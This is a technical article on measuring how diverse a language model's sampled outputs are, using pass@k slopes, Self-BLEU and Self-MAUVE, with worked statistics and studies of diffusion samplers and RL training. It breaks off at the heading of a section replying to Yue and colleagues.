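# Measuring the diversity of sampled language model outputs: pass@k slopes, Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE

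## What it means for sampled outputs to be diverse

The diversity of a language model's outputs is the extent to which they differ from one another. A user who runs the same prompt ten times may get ten different answers, or the same answer ten times in slightly different words. Accuracy scores based on one answer per question cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers use separate measures, including the pass@k slope, Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE. These measure different kinds of variety and do not always rank systems in the same order.

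### Drawing several answers to one prompt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token for its Claude models at about 3.5 English characters. Most models write from left to right. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

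Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same or nearly the same answer every time. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five. One different word near the start changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs. A sample is one complete output drawn this way. For each prompt, k is the number of samples that a measure considers, and n is the number that the researchers draw, which is at least k.

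Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each logit z by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so that token i gets the probability

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. They become 91%, 7% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at temperature 2. Low temperatures make the distribution more peaked and high ones make it flatter (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025, *Control the Temperature*). The extra variety at high temperatures often reduces accuracy.

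As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, although Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

Random sampling does not guarantee variety. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, lists one model's answers to a request for an unconventional cat name, with three answers at each temperature. All six answers at temperatures 0.2 and 0.7 are versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", and four of them include the surname "von Purrington".

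### One prompt or many

Within-prompt diversity is how much the samples for the same prompt differ from each other. It is separate from variety across prompts, because a model can give suitably different replies to a thousand different questions and still tell the same joke whenever someone asks for one.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, affects diversity within and across prompts. They drew 16 samples at temperature 1 for each of 500 prompts. To measure diversity within prompts, they scored each set of 16 separately and averaged the 500 scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they pooled the first sample from every set and scored the pool once. The training substantially reduced diversity within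 prompts, but it reduced diversity across prompts only on some of their measures. Someone deciding whether to run a prompt again needs the within-prompt figure.

### Different words and different answers

Samples can differ in wording, which is form diversity, or in meaning, answer or method, which is content diversity. The distinction comes from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020), for which crowdworkers wrote sets of replies to the same line. In one set of replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the responses range from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" In another, five differently worded replies all amount to "not much". Both sets have form diversity, but only the first has content diversity.

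The same thing happens in arithmetic. Suppose a teacher buys 15 boxes of pens with 12 pens in each, and a model gives four samples in answer to the question of how many pens that makes:

- Sample A: "15 times 12 is 180, so the teacher has 180 pens."
- Sample B: "Each box holds a dozen. Multiplying by the number of boxes gives a total of 180."
- Sample C: "Ten boxes hold 120 pens and five more hold 60, which makes 180."
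- Sample D: "15 times 12 is 170, so the teacher has 170 pens."

A and B share few words but use the same multiplication. C reaches the same total by a different method. D is almost a copy of A, but it is wrong. A measure that compares words will therefore rate A and D as similar and A and B as different, whereas a maths teacher would do the opposite.

A verifier is an automatic check that marks a sample right or wrong. For arithmetic, it usually compares the final number with a reference answer. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Here the verifier passes A, B and C and fails D. Because A, B and C get the same mark, a measure that uses only these marks cannot show whether the passing samples use one method or two. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single sample for a given problem passes.

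Real solutions show the same mismatch. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe three correct solutions to one maths problem. Two use the discriminant of a quadratic but differ in their algebra. The third uses a different method but shares much of its notation with one of the first two. Common diversity measures scored the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than the pair with similar notation but different methods. The team counted two solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Annotators using this definition agreed on only 80% of 80 solution pairs.

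How large a difference must be to count also depends on what the answers are for. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. By that standard, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. Sample C would be useful to a pupil learning mental arithmetic but not to someone who only needs to order the pens.

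Raising the temperature may do little to make outputs more diverse in content. Tevet and Berant found that measures based on word sequences tracked temperature closely but were far worse than human judges at detecting diversity of meaning. They concluded that temperature mostly changes form. They tested GPT-2-generation models in 2020, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

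### Why people measure it

Further training can make a model's outputs less diverse. Many developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems that have a verifier, rewarding the samples that pass. The usual evidence of lost diversity comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the verifier, averaged over problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one such run on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop is small (it would be about one problem on a test of 30), but the pattern is common enough to have a name. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses "diversity collapse" for gains at one attempt that come with losses at many.

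In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered pass@64 in all four code settings but raised it in maths.

Training can also affect variety of wording and variety of meaning in opposite ways, so a measure of wording alone can miss a loss of variety in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training stages, drawing 16 samples per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the fully trained models' 16 final answers amounted to about 1.3 distinct answers in meaning, though their wording was at least as varied as before. On story prompts, one trained model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

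Some of the lost diversity is harmless, because wrong answers add variety too and it shrinks when a model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with a verifier to measure how much of the fall in diversity remained among correct outputs alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the fall remained. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, only 38% remained, so most of the fall there came from fewer mistakes.

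The other practical reason is that diversity affects whether extra attempts are worth the computation. Sixteen attempts take roughly sixteen times as much computation as one, and the extra attempts help little if they all repeat the same mistake. Lee and colleagues found that extra attempts brought larger gains when the set of candidate solutions included several distinct approaches.

A faster way of drawing samples raises the same worry as further training. It may keep single-answer accuracy intact and still steer every run towards the same few answers. The three measures test for this in different ways:

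- The pass@k slope is the slope of the line fitted to pass@k against log k, given here in percentage points per doubling of k. A higher slope counts as more diverse.
- Self-BLEU is the average overlap of each sample with the other samples in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Lower counts as more diverse.
- Self-MAUVE splits one model's samples into two random halves and applies MAUVE, a score of at most 1 for how closely two collections of texts match as distributions. Lower counts as more diverse.

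The slope needs a verifier or some other score for each answer. Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE need only the texts.

### The NI Sampling study

*NI Sampling* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a faster sampler for text diffusion models, reports all three measures side by side in an appendix. A text diffusion model starts with every position in the answer masked and predicts all the tokens at once. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again and repeats until no masked positions are left.

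The team ran the diversity tests on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025). It is no longer the state of the art for its type. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao et al., 2025) scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min et al., 2026) reports an eight-billion-parameter successor that scores 16.5 points higher on the HumanEval coding test. This limits what we can conclude about current models from the study. It matters less for comparing measures, since only the sampler changes and the model's weights stay the same.

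A sampler for a diffusion model has to decide which predicted tokens to keep at each step. Keeping many at once saves time, but the model predicts each masked position without knowing which tokens the software will draw at the others, so tokens revealed together may not fit together. Liu and colleagues compared four samplers:

- **Full-step** reveals one token per step, at the position where the model is most confident. An answer of 256 tokens takes 256 steps.
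- **Confidence threshold** reveals every token whose probability exceeds a set value, typically 0.9.
- **Old indicator** adds a small neural network, about a hundredth of the size of the language model, that scores each masked position and decides whether to reveal its token. To train it, the team recorded complete runs of the model and went back through them, marking which tokens the software could have revealed earlier without changing the rest of the run. In these runs the software always took the most probable token.
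- **New indicator** is the same kind of network retrained on runs with tokens drawn at random at temperature 1.0.

The retraining responded to a reviewer's concern that a network trained only on deterministic runs might overfit to them and pull random runs back towards the same text. Liu and colleagues argue that even the old indicator could make samples more varied than the confidence threshold does, because the indicator accepts more tokens per step, which gives a random draw more chances to send the run in a new direction. Both arguments are plausible, and the diversity tests check them.

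All tests ran at temperature 1.0. At each masked position the software drew a token at random instead of taking the most probable one, and the sampler then decided which of the drawn tokens to keep. For every problem the team generated k answers from different random seeds. They did not apply every measure to every data set:

| Data set | Task | pass@k | Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
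| HumanEval | Writing short programs | Up to k = 16 | No |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | Up to k = 8 | Yes |
| SQuAD completion | Completing a text | Up to k = 8 | Yes |
| SQuADv2 | Answering questions about a passage | Up to k = 8, with a graded score (F1) in place of right or wrong | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | No | Yes |

All three measures can be compared on the same samplers only for GSM8K and the two SQuAD tasks. Liu and colleagues use the pass@k slope as their main measure of diversity.

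## How to compute a pass@k slope

To compute a pass@k slope, researchers draw n samples for every problem and run the verifier on each sample. They use the passes and failures to estimate pass@k at several values of k, then plot the estimates against log k and fit a straight line. The range of k, the temperature and the number of samples all affect the slope, sometimes by more than the difference between the samplers being compared.

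### From passes and failures to pass@k

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems where at least one passes, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019. The result is correct on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that has since become standard. They drew more than k samples per problem and used all of them. If c of the n samples pass, the estimate for that problem is

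1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of sets of k samples in which none passes. If fewer than k samples failed, no such set exists, so the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model passes on 2 of 10 samples and k is 3. Of the 120 possible sets of three samples, 56 contain only failures, so the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533.

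The plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses c/n as the success probability. Chen and colleagues showed that it is too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

The standard estimator avoids this error because the n samples are independent, so any k of them are equivalent to k fresh draws. Each set of k samples therefore has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, and averaging over all the sets keeps that expected value, which makes the estimator unbiased. The plug-in estimate instead amounts to drawing k times with replacement from the same ten samples, so it can count one failure as several separate attempts.

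For example, with p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, the true pass@2 is 75%. Two samples contain no pass a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and two passes a quarter of the time. The unbiased estimates for these outcomes are 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75% when weighted by probability. The plug-in estimates are 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5% with the same weights.

Drawing more samples shrinks the gap, but Chen and colleagues found that some gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The plug-in estimate is therefore a poor basis for comparison, because a team that draws more samples will tend to report a higher score for the same model.

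An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate on a single problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that a problem with no passes gets an estimate of 0 at every k, although its true success probability may be small rather than zero. They also warn that pass@k must be calculated for each problem before averaging. For example, if a model always solves one of a test's two problems and never solves the other, its pass@2 is 50%, but putting its average success rate of 50% into the single-problem formula would give 75%.

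For large n, the two counts in the formula become very large, such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues therefore supplied code that computes the fraction as the product of (1 − k/i) for every i from n−c+1 to n. In the example, that is (1 − 3/9) × (1 − 3/10) = 0.467, the same as 56/120.

The formula only works if the samples are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which n is the number of test cases run on one program. These test cases all check a single attempt, so they give no information about what another attempt would do. For graded scores, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the best score in each set and averages over sets in the same way.

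### Fitting the line

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with the estimator, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Liu and colleagues report these HumanEval pass@k scores for full-step sampling, which reveals one token at a time: 36.99% at k = 1, 44.69% at k = 2, 51.43% at k = 4, 57.81% at k = 8 and 63.76% at k = 16.

In base 2, the logarithms of these five values of k are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. Its slope is

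Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

where x is the logarithm of k, y is pass@k, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Since x̄ is 2, the five values of x lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 away from it, and the squares of these distances add up to 10. The slope is therefore

(−2 × 36.99 − 1 × 44.69 + 0 × 51.43 + 1 × 57.81 + 2 × 63.76) / 10 = 66.66 / 10 = 6.67

This matches the published slope. Liu and colleagues label it only as a slope against log k, but the match shows that the logarithm is base 2 and the unit is percentage points per doubling of k. The same data would give a slope of about 9.6 with natural logarithms and about 22.1 with base-10 logarithms, so slopes from two papers are directly comparable only if they use the same base.

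The middle point has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the slope, and the difference between pass@1 and pass@16 accounts for 80% of it. Dividing that difference by four, the number of doublings from 1 to 16, gives 6.69, which is almost the same slope.

The next table gives the HumanEval results for all four samplers. The last column repeats the fit without k = 16.

| Sampler | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | Slope, k = 1 to 16 | Slope, k = 1 to 8 |
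|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-step | 36.99 | 44.69 | 51.43 | 57.81 | 63.76 | 6.67 | 6.92 |
| Confidence threshold | 36.82 | 44.35 | 51.02 | 57.40 | 63.10 | 6.56 | 6.84 |
| Old indicator | 36.43 | 44.13 | 51.09 | 57.63 | 63.62 | 6.79 | 7.06 |
| New indicator | 36.70 | 44.38 | 51.34 | 58.03 | 64.33 | 6.89 | 7.10 |

The new indicator has the steepest slope and the confidence threshold has the shallowest, but they differ by only 0.33 percentage points per doubling of k. The pass@16 scores of these two samplers differ by 1.23 percentage points, or about two of the 164 problems.

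### Choices that change the slope

Pass@k does not rise in a perfectly straight line, so the slope depends on the range of k. For full-step sampling, each doubling of k adds less than the one before: 7.70, 6.74, 6.38 and 5.95 points. Leaving out k = 16 raises the slope from 6.67 to 6.92, a change slightly larger than the gap between full-step sampling and the new indicator. The four samplers keep the same order over either range, but comparing slopes over different ranges can be misleading. An example would be comparing a HumanEval slope up to k = 16 with one from the data sets on which Liu and colleagues stopped at k = 8.

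The line fits worse as scores approach 100%. For a single problem, let q be the chance that k samples all fail. The chance that 2k samples all fail is q², so doubling k raises the chance of success by q − q². This gain is largest, at 25 points, when q is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as success becomes nearly certain. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, full-step sampling scores 76.95%, 84.83%, 89.99% and 93.48% at k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the gains per doubling are 7.88, 5.16 and 3.49 points. The fitted slope of 5.47 doesn't show this decline, and gains of that size cannot continue for long, because all further doublings together can add at most 6.52 points. Publishing the pass@k values next to the slope, as Liu and colleagues do, lets readers see the decline.

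When the number of samples per problem, n, equals k, there is only one possible set of k samples, so the estimator becomes the share of problems solved at least once (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*). Researchers usually draw more samples than the largest k, which reduces the noise there without changing the expected slope. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses 20 samples for checks during training and 128 for full evaluations.

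*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this noise can get for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the model that Liu and colleagues used, with 32 samples per problem. For HumanEval at k = 16, the worst-case 95% margin of error is ±5.0 percentage points. With only 16 samples, it would be about ±7.7. These are upper limits, which would apply only if every problem had the success probability that makes the estimate noisiest. The paper recommends an n of two to four times k, which is enough to detect a ten-point difference between samplers but not a one-point difference.

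Liu and colleagues describe generating k answers per problem, but for their HumanEval figures they must have drawn more than 16 samples per problem or averaged several runs. A single set of 16 samples per problem would give a whole number of solved problems, and their score of 63.76% corresponds to 104.6 problems out of 164.

**Temperature.** All the points used to compute a slope need to come from the same temperature. Higher temperatures tend to lower accuracy on the first attempt but help when there are many attempts. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models, with 679 million parameters, did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Reporting each k at its own best temperature is a reasonable way to show what a model can achieve, but a line through those points does not describe any single way of sampling.

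Temperature can have a large effect on the slope. At temperature 0.5, Fang and colleagues measured 41.0% at k = 1 and 57.3% at k = 16 for LLaDA's default method, which also reveals one token per step. The slope averages 4.1 points per doubling of k, compared with 6.7 in Liu and colleagues' results at temperature 1.0. This difference is about eight times the gap between the steepest and shallowest slopes in the table. Temperature may not explain all of it, because the two teams used different evaluation software and Fang and colleagues generated the text in blocks of 32 tokens.

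### How much of a difference is noise

A slope is subject to chance in both the samples the model happens to produce and the problems the test happens to contain. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of error for the average pass rate. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the first, while adding problems reduces both.

Treating every sample as independent ignores the variation between tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a standard error of 0.073 when they grouped the attempts by task. Pooling all 400 attempts gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure.

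The standard error that regression software reports for a fitted line is also misleading. For the full-step row it is 0.19. The software calculates it from the five points' distances from the line, so it mostly reflects the slight bend in the curve. It also assumes that the points are independent, but all five may come from the same samples. A different set of problems could move the whole curve while barely changing the points' distances from the line.

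A bootstrap over problems gives a better answer. It imitates the drawing of a new test by reusing the problems at hand:

1. Draw 164 problems at random from the 164, putting each one back after drawing it. Some problems will appear several times and others not at all. Each keeps all its samples.
2. Average pass@k over the drawn problems at every k, and fit the line again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and record the slopes.
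4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

Comparing two samplers requires computing both slopes on the same problems in each draw and finding the range of their difference. An unusually hard draw lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. If the range includes zero, the data do not establish which sampler has the steeper slope.

For these five values of k, the overall slope is a weighted sum of pass@k values, so it equals the average of the slopes for the individual problems. A quicker way to get nearly the same standard error as the bootstrap is therefore to divide the standard deviation of the 164 individual slopes by the square root of 164. For the error from limited samples on one problem, *MaP* (2025) uses the delta method, an approximation that gives the variance of the pass@k estimate as about k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n when n is large.

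Zhang, Lu and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap repetitions to compute 95% intervals on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. One method they tested was a hybrid in which a base model generates the text except at the roughly 4% of positions where its top-ranked token differs from that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. At those positions, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.8 to 11.0 points. The hybrid's lead over the base model was almost as large, at 5.9 points, but its interval included zero, running from −0.3 to 10.7. A lead of about six points at k = 256 can therefore be hard to distinguish from chance on a test of this size.

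Liu and colleagues give no error bars for their slopes, and a bootstrap would need the results for each problem, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. If the success probabilities of the HumanEval problems follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.18 and 0.31, the model nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves many others. This assumption reproduces the full-step row to within 2 points at every k and implies that the slopes of individual problems have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Dividing by the square root of 164, the number of problems, gives a standard error of 0.55 for the overall slope, even with unlimited samples. With 32 samples per problem, the full-step result would be roughly 6.7 ± 1.2.

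The comparison between samplers is more precise because all four used the same problems. If two samplers had the same success probability on every problem, their slopes would still differ by chance. In 95% of experiments, the gap would be at most about 0.7 points with 32 samples per problem, or about 1.1 points with 16. Lowering that limit below 0.25 points would take roughly 250 samples per problem.

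Gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 are therefore too small to rank the four samplers on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on random runs increased diversity, but chance could easily produce the rise from 6.79 to 6.89 between the old and new indicators. Their more modest conclusion, that the indicators are comparable to the slower methods, fits the data better. At 32 samples per problem, the new indicator's lead of 0.22 over full-step sampling would be compatible with a true difference anywhere from a loss of about 0.5 to a gain of about 0.9.

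Larger effects do show up in the slope. Fang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which position to reveal next, again with one token per step at temperature 0.5. Between k = 1 and k = 16, HumanEval scores rose by an average of 4.1 points per doubling of k when the sampler chose the position with the most confident prediction. They rose by 7.1 points when it chose the position with the lowest entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, and by 8.8 points when it chose positions at random.

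## What the pass@k slope rewards and what it cannot see

In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, choosing positions at random gave the steepest pass@k slope. The random order may have led the model to a wider range of good solutions, or it may only have made each attempt less reliable. The slope alone cannot show which happened, because it depends on how often samples pass and not on what they contain.

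### Why only the success probability matters

On a problem with success probability p, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the problems gives

pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

The only property of the samples that this formula uses is the success probability on each problem. Two models with the same success probability on every problem therefore have the same pass@k at every k, and the same slope, however different their answers look. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with measured curves for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and found a close match.

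Doubling k raises pass@k on a problem by at most 25 points, and it does so when (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k samples fail, is one half. This happens at k = 1 for a problem with p = 0.5, between k = 6 and k = 7 for p = 0.1, and at about k = 69 for p = 0.01. The range of k therefore determines which problems contribute most to the slope. A slope from k = 1 to k = 16 mainly reflects problems that the model solves between half the time and about one time in 24.

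At k = 1, the gain from doubling k is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that, of two samples for the same problem, one passes and the other fails. For example, pass@k for full-step sampling on HumanEval rose by 7.70 points between k = 1 and k = 2, so two samples for the same problem would have different results about 15% of the time. The slope therefore measures diversity only in whether samples pass. It is zero when the samples for each problem are identical, and also when they differ but all pass or all fail.

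### Three models with very different slopes

Three imaginary models take the same test. The even model has a success probability of 0.5 on every problem. The all-or-nothing model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others. The guesser picks at random among four options, so its success probability is 0.25 on every problem.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Slope |
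|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50.0 | 75.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 | 16.8 |
| All-or-nothing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Guesser | 25.0 | 43.8 | 68.4 | 90.0 | 22.0 |

The guesser has the steepest slope, although the even model scores higher at every k. No model could have a noticeably steeper slope than the guesser. Over this range of k, the highest possible slope is about 22.0, which a model reaches when its success probability is about 0.26 on every problem, and blind guessing among four options succeeds with probability 0.25.

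Guessing matters less when the correct answer is hard to hit by accident. A program that passes a good set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, but many maths tests check only a final number. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model solved every problem at least once. Random guessing among the 30 values would solve an expected 98.7% of the problems with only 128 guesses each.

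The slope also penalises reliability. If the even model improved until it solved each problem on 90% of attempts, its pass@k would rise at every k, but its slope would fall from 16.8 to 3.1. A fall in slope after training may therefore mean only that the model gets more problems right on the first attempt.

Comparing models with the same pass@1 removes part of this difficulty. The even and all-or-nothing models both score 50% at k = 1, and their slopes differ because they spread their successes differently over the problems. But the all-or-nothing model's slope would be zero even if it wrote a new proof in every sample for the problems it solves.

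For the same reason, the slope cannot distinguish one correct solution from many. In the boxes-of-pens example, a model that always multiplies and a model that uses three methods have the same slope if they are right equally often. Variety among the wrong answers doesn't affect the slope either.

Slopes from different data sets can't be used to compare diversity. Full-step sampling has a lower slope on GSM8K than on HumanEval, but this does not show that the maths answers are more alike. The model solves far more of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, which leaves fewer problems for later attempts to solve.

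### Training that changed diversity but not pass@8

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) looked for this blind spot in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 1,500 GSM8K problems in two ways.

**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the software draws a group of samples, eight in this case, and the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. Each sample then gets an advantage:

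advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight samples pass, each passing sample gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

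**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT)** also starts with eight samples per problem, but it keeps only the shortest one that passes and trains the model to reproduce it token by token. The team also ran a version of RFT with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 100 other GSM8K problems, with 32 samples per problem at temperature 1.0. They tracked diversity during training with three measures. Token entropy is the average spread of the model's probabilities for the next token. Answer entropy is the spread of the final answers to a problem, and unique answers is the number of different final answers.

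| Measure | RFT | RFT with penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Change in unique answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Final pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| Final pass@8 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Final pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

In every seed, all three diversity measures rose under RFT and fell under GRPO. Pass@1 was clearly higher for GRPO, but the differences at k = 8 and k = 32 were within the margin of error. The experiment could have missed real differences of 2 or 3 points at those values of k.

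The pass@k slope would have ranked RFT above GRPO, as the diversity measures did. Between k = 1 and k = 32, pass@k rose by an average of 8.0 points per doubling for RFT and 6.7 for GRPO. The whole gap comes from GRPO's higher pass@1, since the two methods have almost the same pass@32. A model that simply made more mistakes on its first attempt would show the same steeper rise.

Accuracy also distorts the count of unique answers. Each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, so a more accurate model has fewer wrong samples and fewer chances to give different answers. Rath and colleagues therefore took four wrong samples per problem and measured the share of distinct answers among them. The share was 87.3% for GRPO and 89.8% for RFT. This gap is much smaller than the original one, most of which came from accuracy.

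They also measured distinct-3 on the correct solutions alone. This is the share of three-word sequences that are unique when all of a problem's correct solutions are pooled. It was 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 for RFT, a gap of about 15%. GRPO's solutions were longer, and longer texts tend to repeat more sequences, so the team cut every solution to at most 157 words, which left a gap of 14%.

That check does not remove every effect of accuracy. GRPO had about 11% more correct solutions, and pooling more text lowers distinct-3. Even if the extra solutions contained no new sequences, this would lower the score by only about 10% on average, so it could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Distinct-3 also measures wording rather than method. GRPO's correct solutions were phrased more alike, but the experiment does not establish that they used fewer methods.

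The team then tested the models on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, because scores on GSM8K were already close to 100% at large k. Pass@1 was only 20% to 23%, and pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO was ahead of RFT at k = 1 and k = 2, but from k = 4 the difference was again too small to detect. The starting model scored higher than every trained version at every k. RFT was 3 to 3.5 points below it up to k = 4, a statistically clear loss, while GRPO's deficit was within the margin of error. GRPO therefore led RFT on these problems because it lost less accuracy in training, which a comparison without the starting model would not have shown.

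These results all come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The distinct-3 figures rest on two seeds because a logging error destroyed some of the GSM8K samples. GRPO and RFT differ in several ways, and the experiment does not show which of them affects diversity. The direction of the effect may not carry over to other models. Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models with seven to eight billion parameters. The argument about pass@k does not depend on the direction, because it follows from the formula.

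### The case for pass@k

Pass@k is still the right measure for some questions. If a verifier can pick out a correct answer, pass@k directly measures the benefit of extra attempts, and the user may not care whether the correct answers differ.

Pass@k also indicates what further training could achieve. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) uses it for diffusion language models on the grounds that reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct solutions that the model samples. With GRPO in groups of eight, for instance, pass@8 is the expected share of problems for which a group contains at least one correct sample to reinforce.

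Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for large values of k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They asked whether reinforcement learning with a verifier teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so they counted a problem as solvable by a model if at least one of up to 1,024 samples passed.

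The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The maths models were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

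The team also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, testing it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Average rise per doubling of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 7.36 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 5.40 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 4.94 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 4.45 |

The slope in the last column is the gap between pass@1 and pass@256 divided by eight, the number of doublings from 1 to 256. It falls by 40%, mostly because the model's first attempts improved. Of the 23.3 points by which the gap shrank, 18.1 came from higher pass@1 and 5.2 from problems that the model no longer solved in 256 attempts. The slope therefore greatly exaggerates the loss of coverage, which the pass@256 column shows directly.

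Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. The starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

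They also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the starting model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still fell behind the starting model. But a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model stayed ahead of its starting model at every k. The team concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often reduces the range of solutions it can find.

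### Replies to Yue and colleagues

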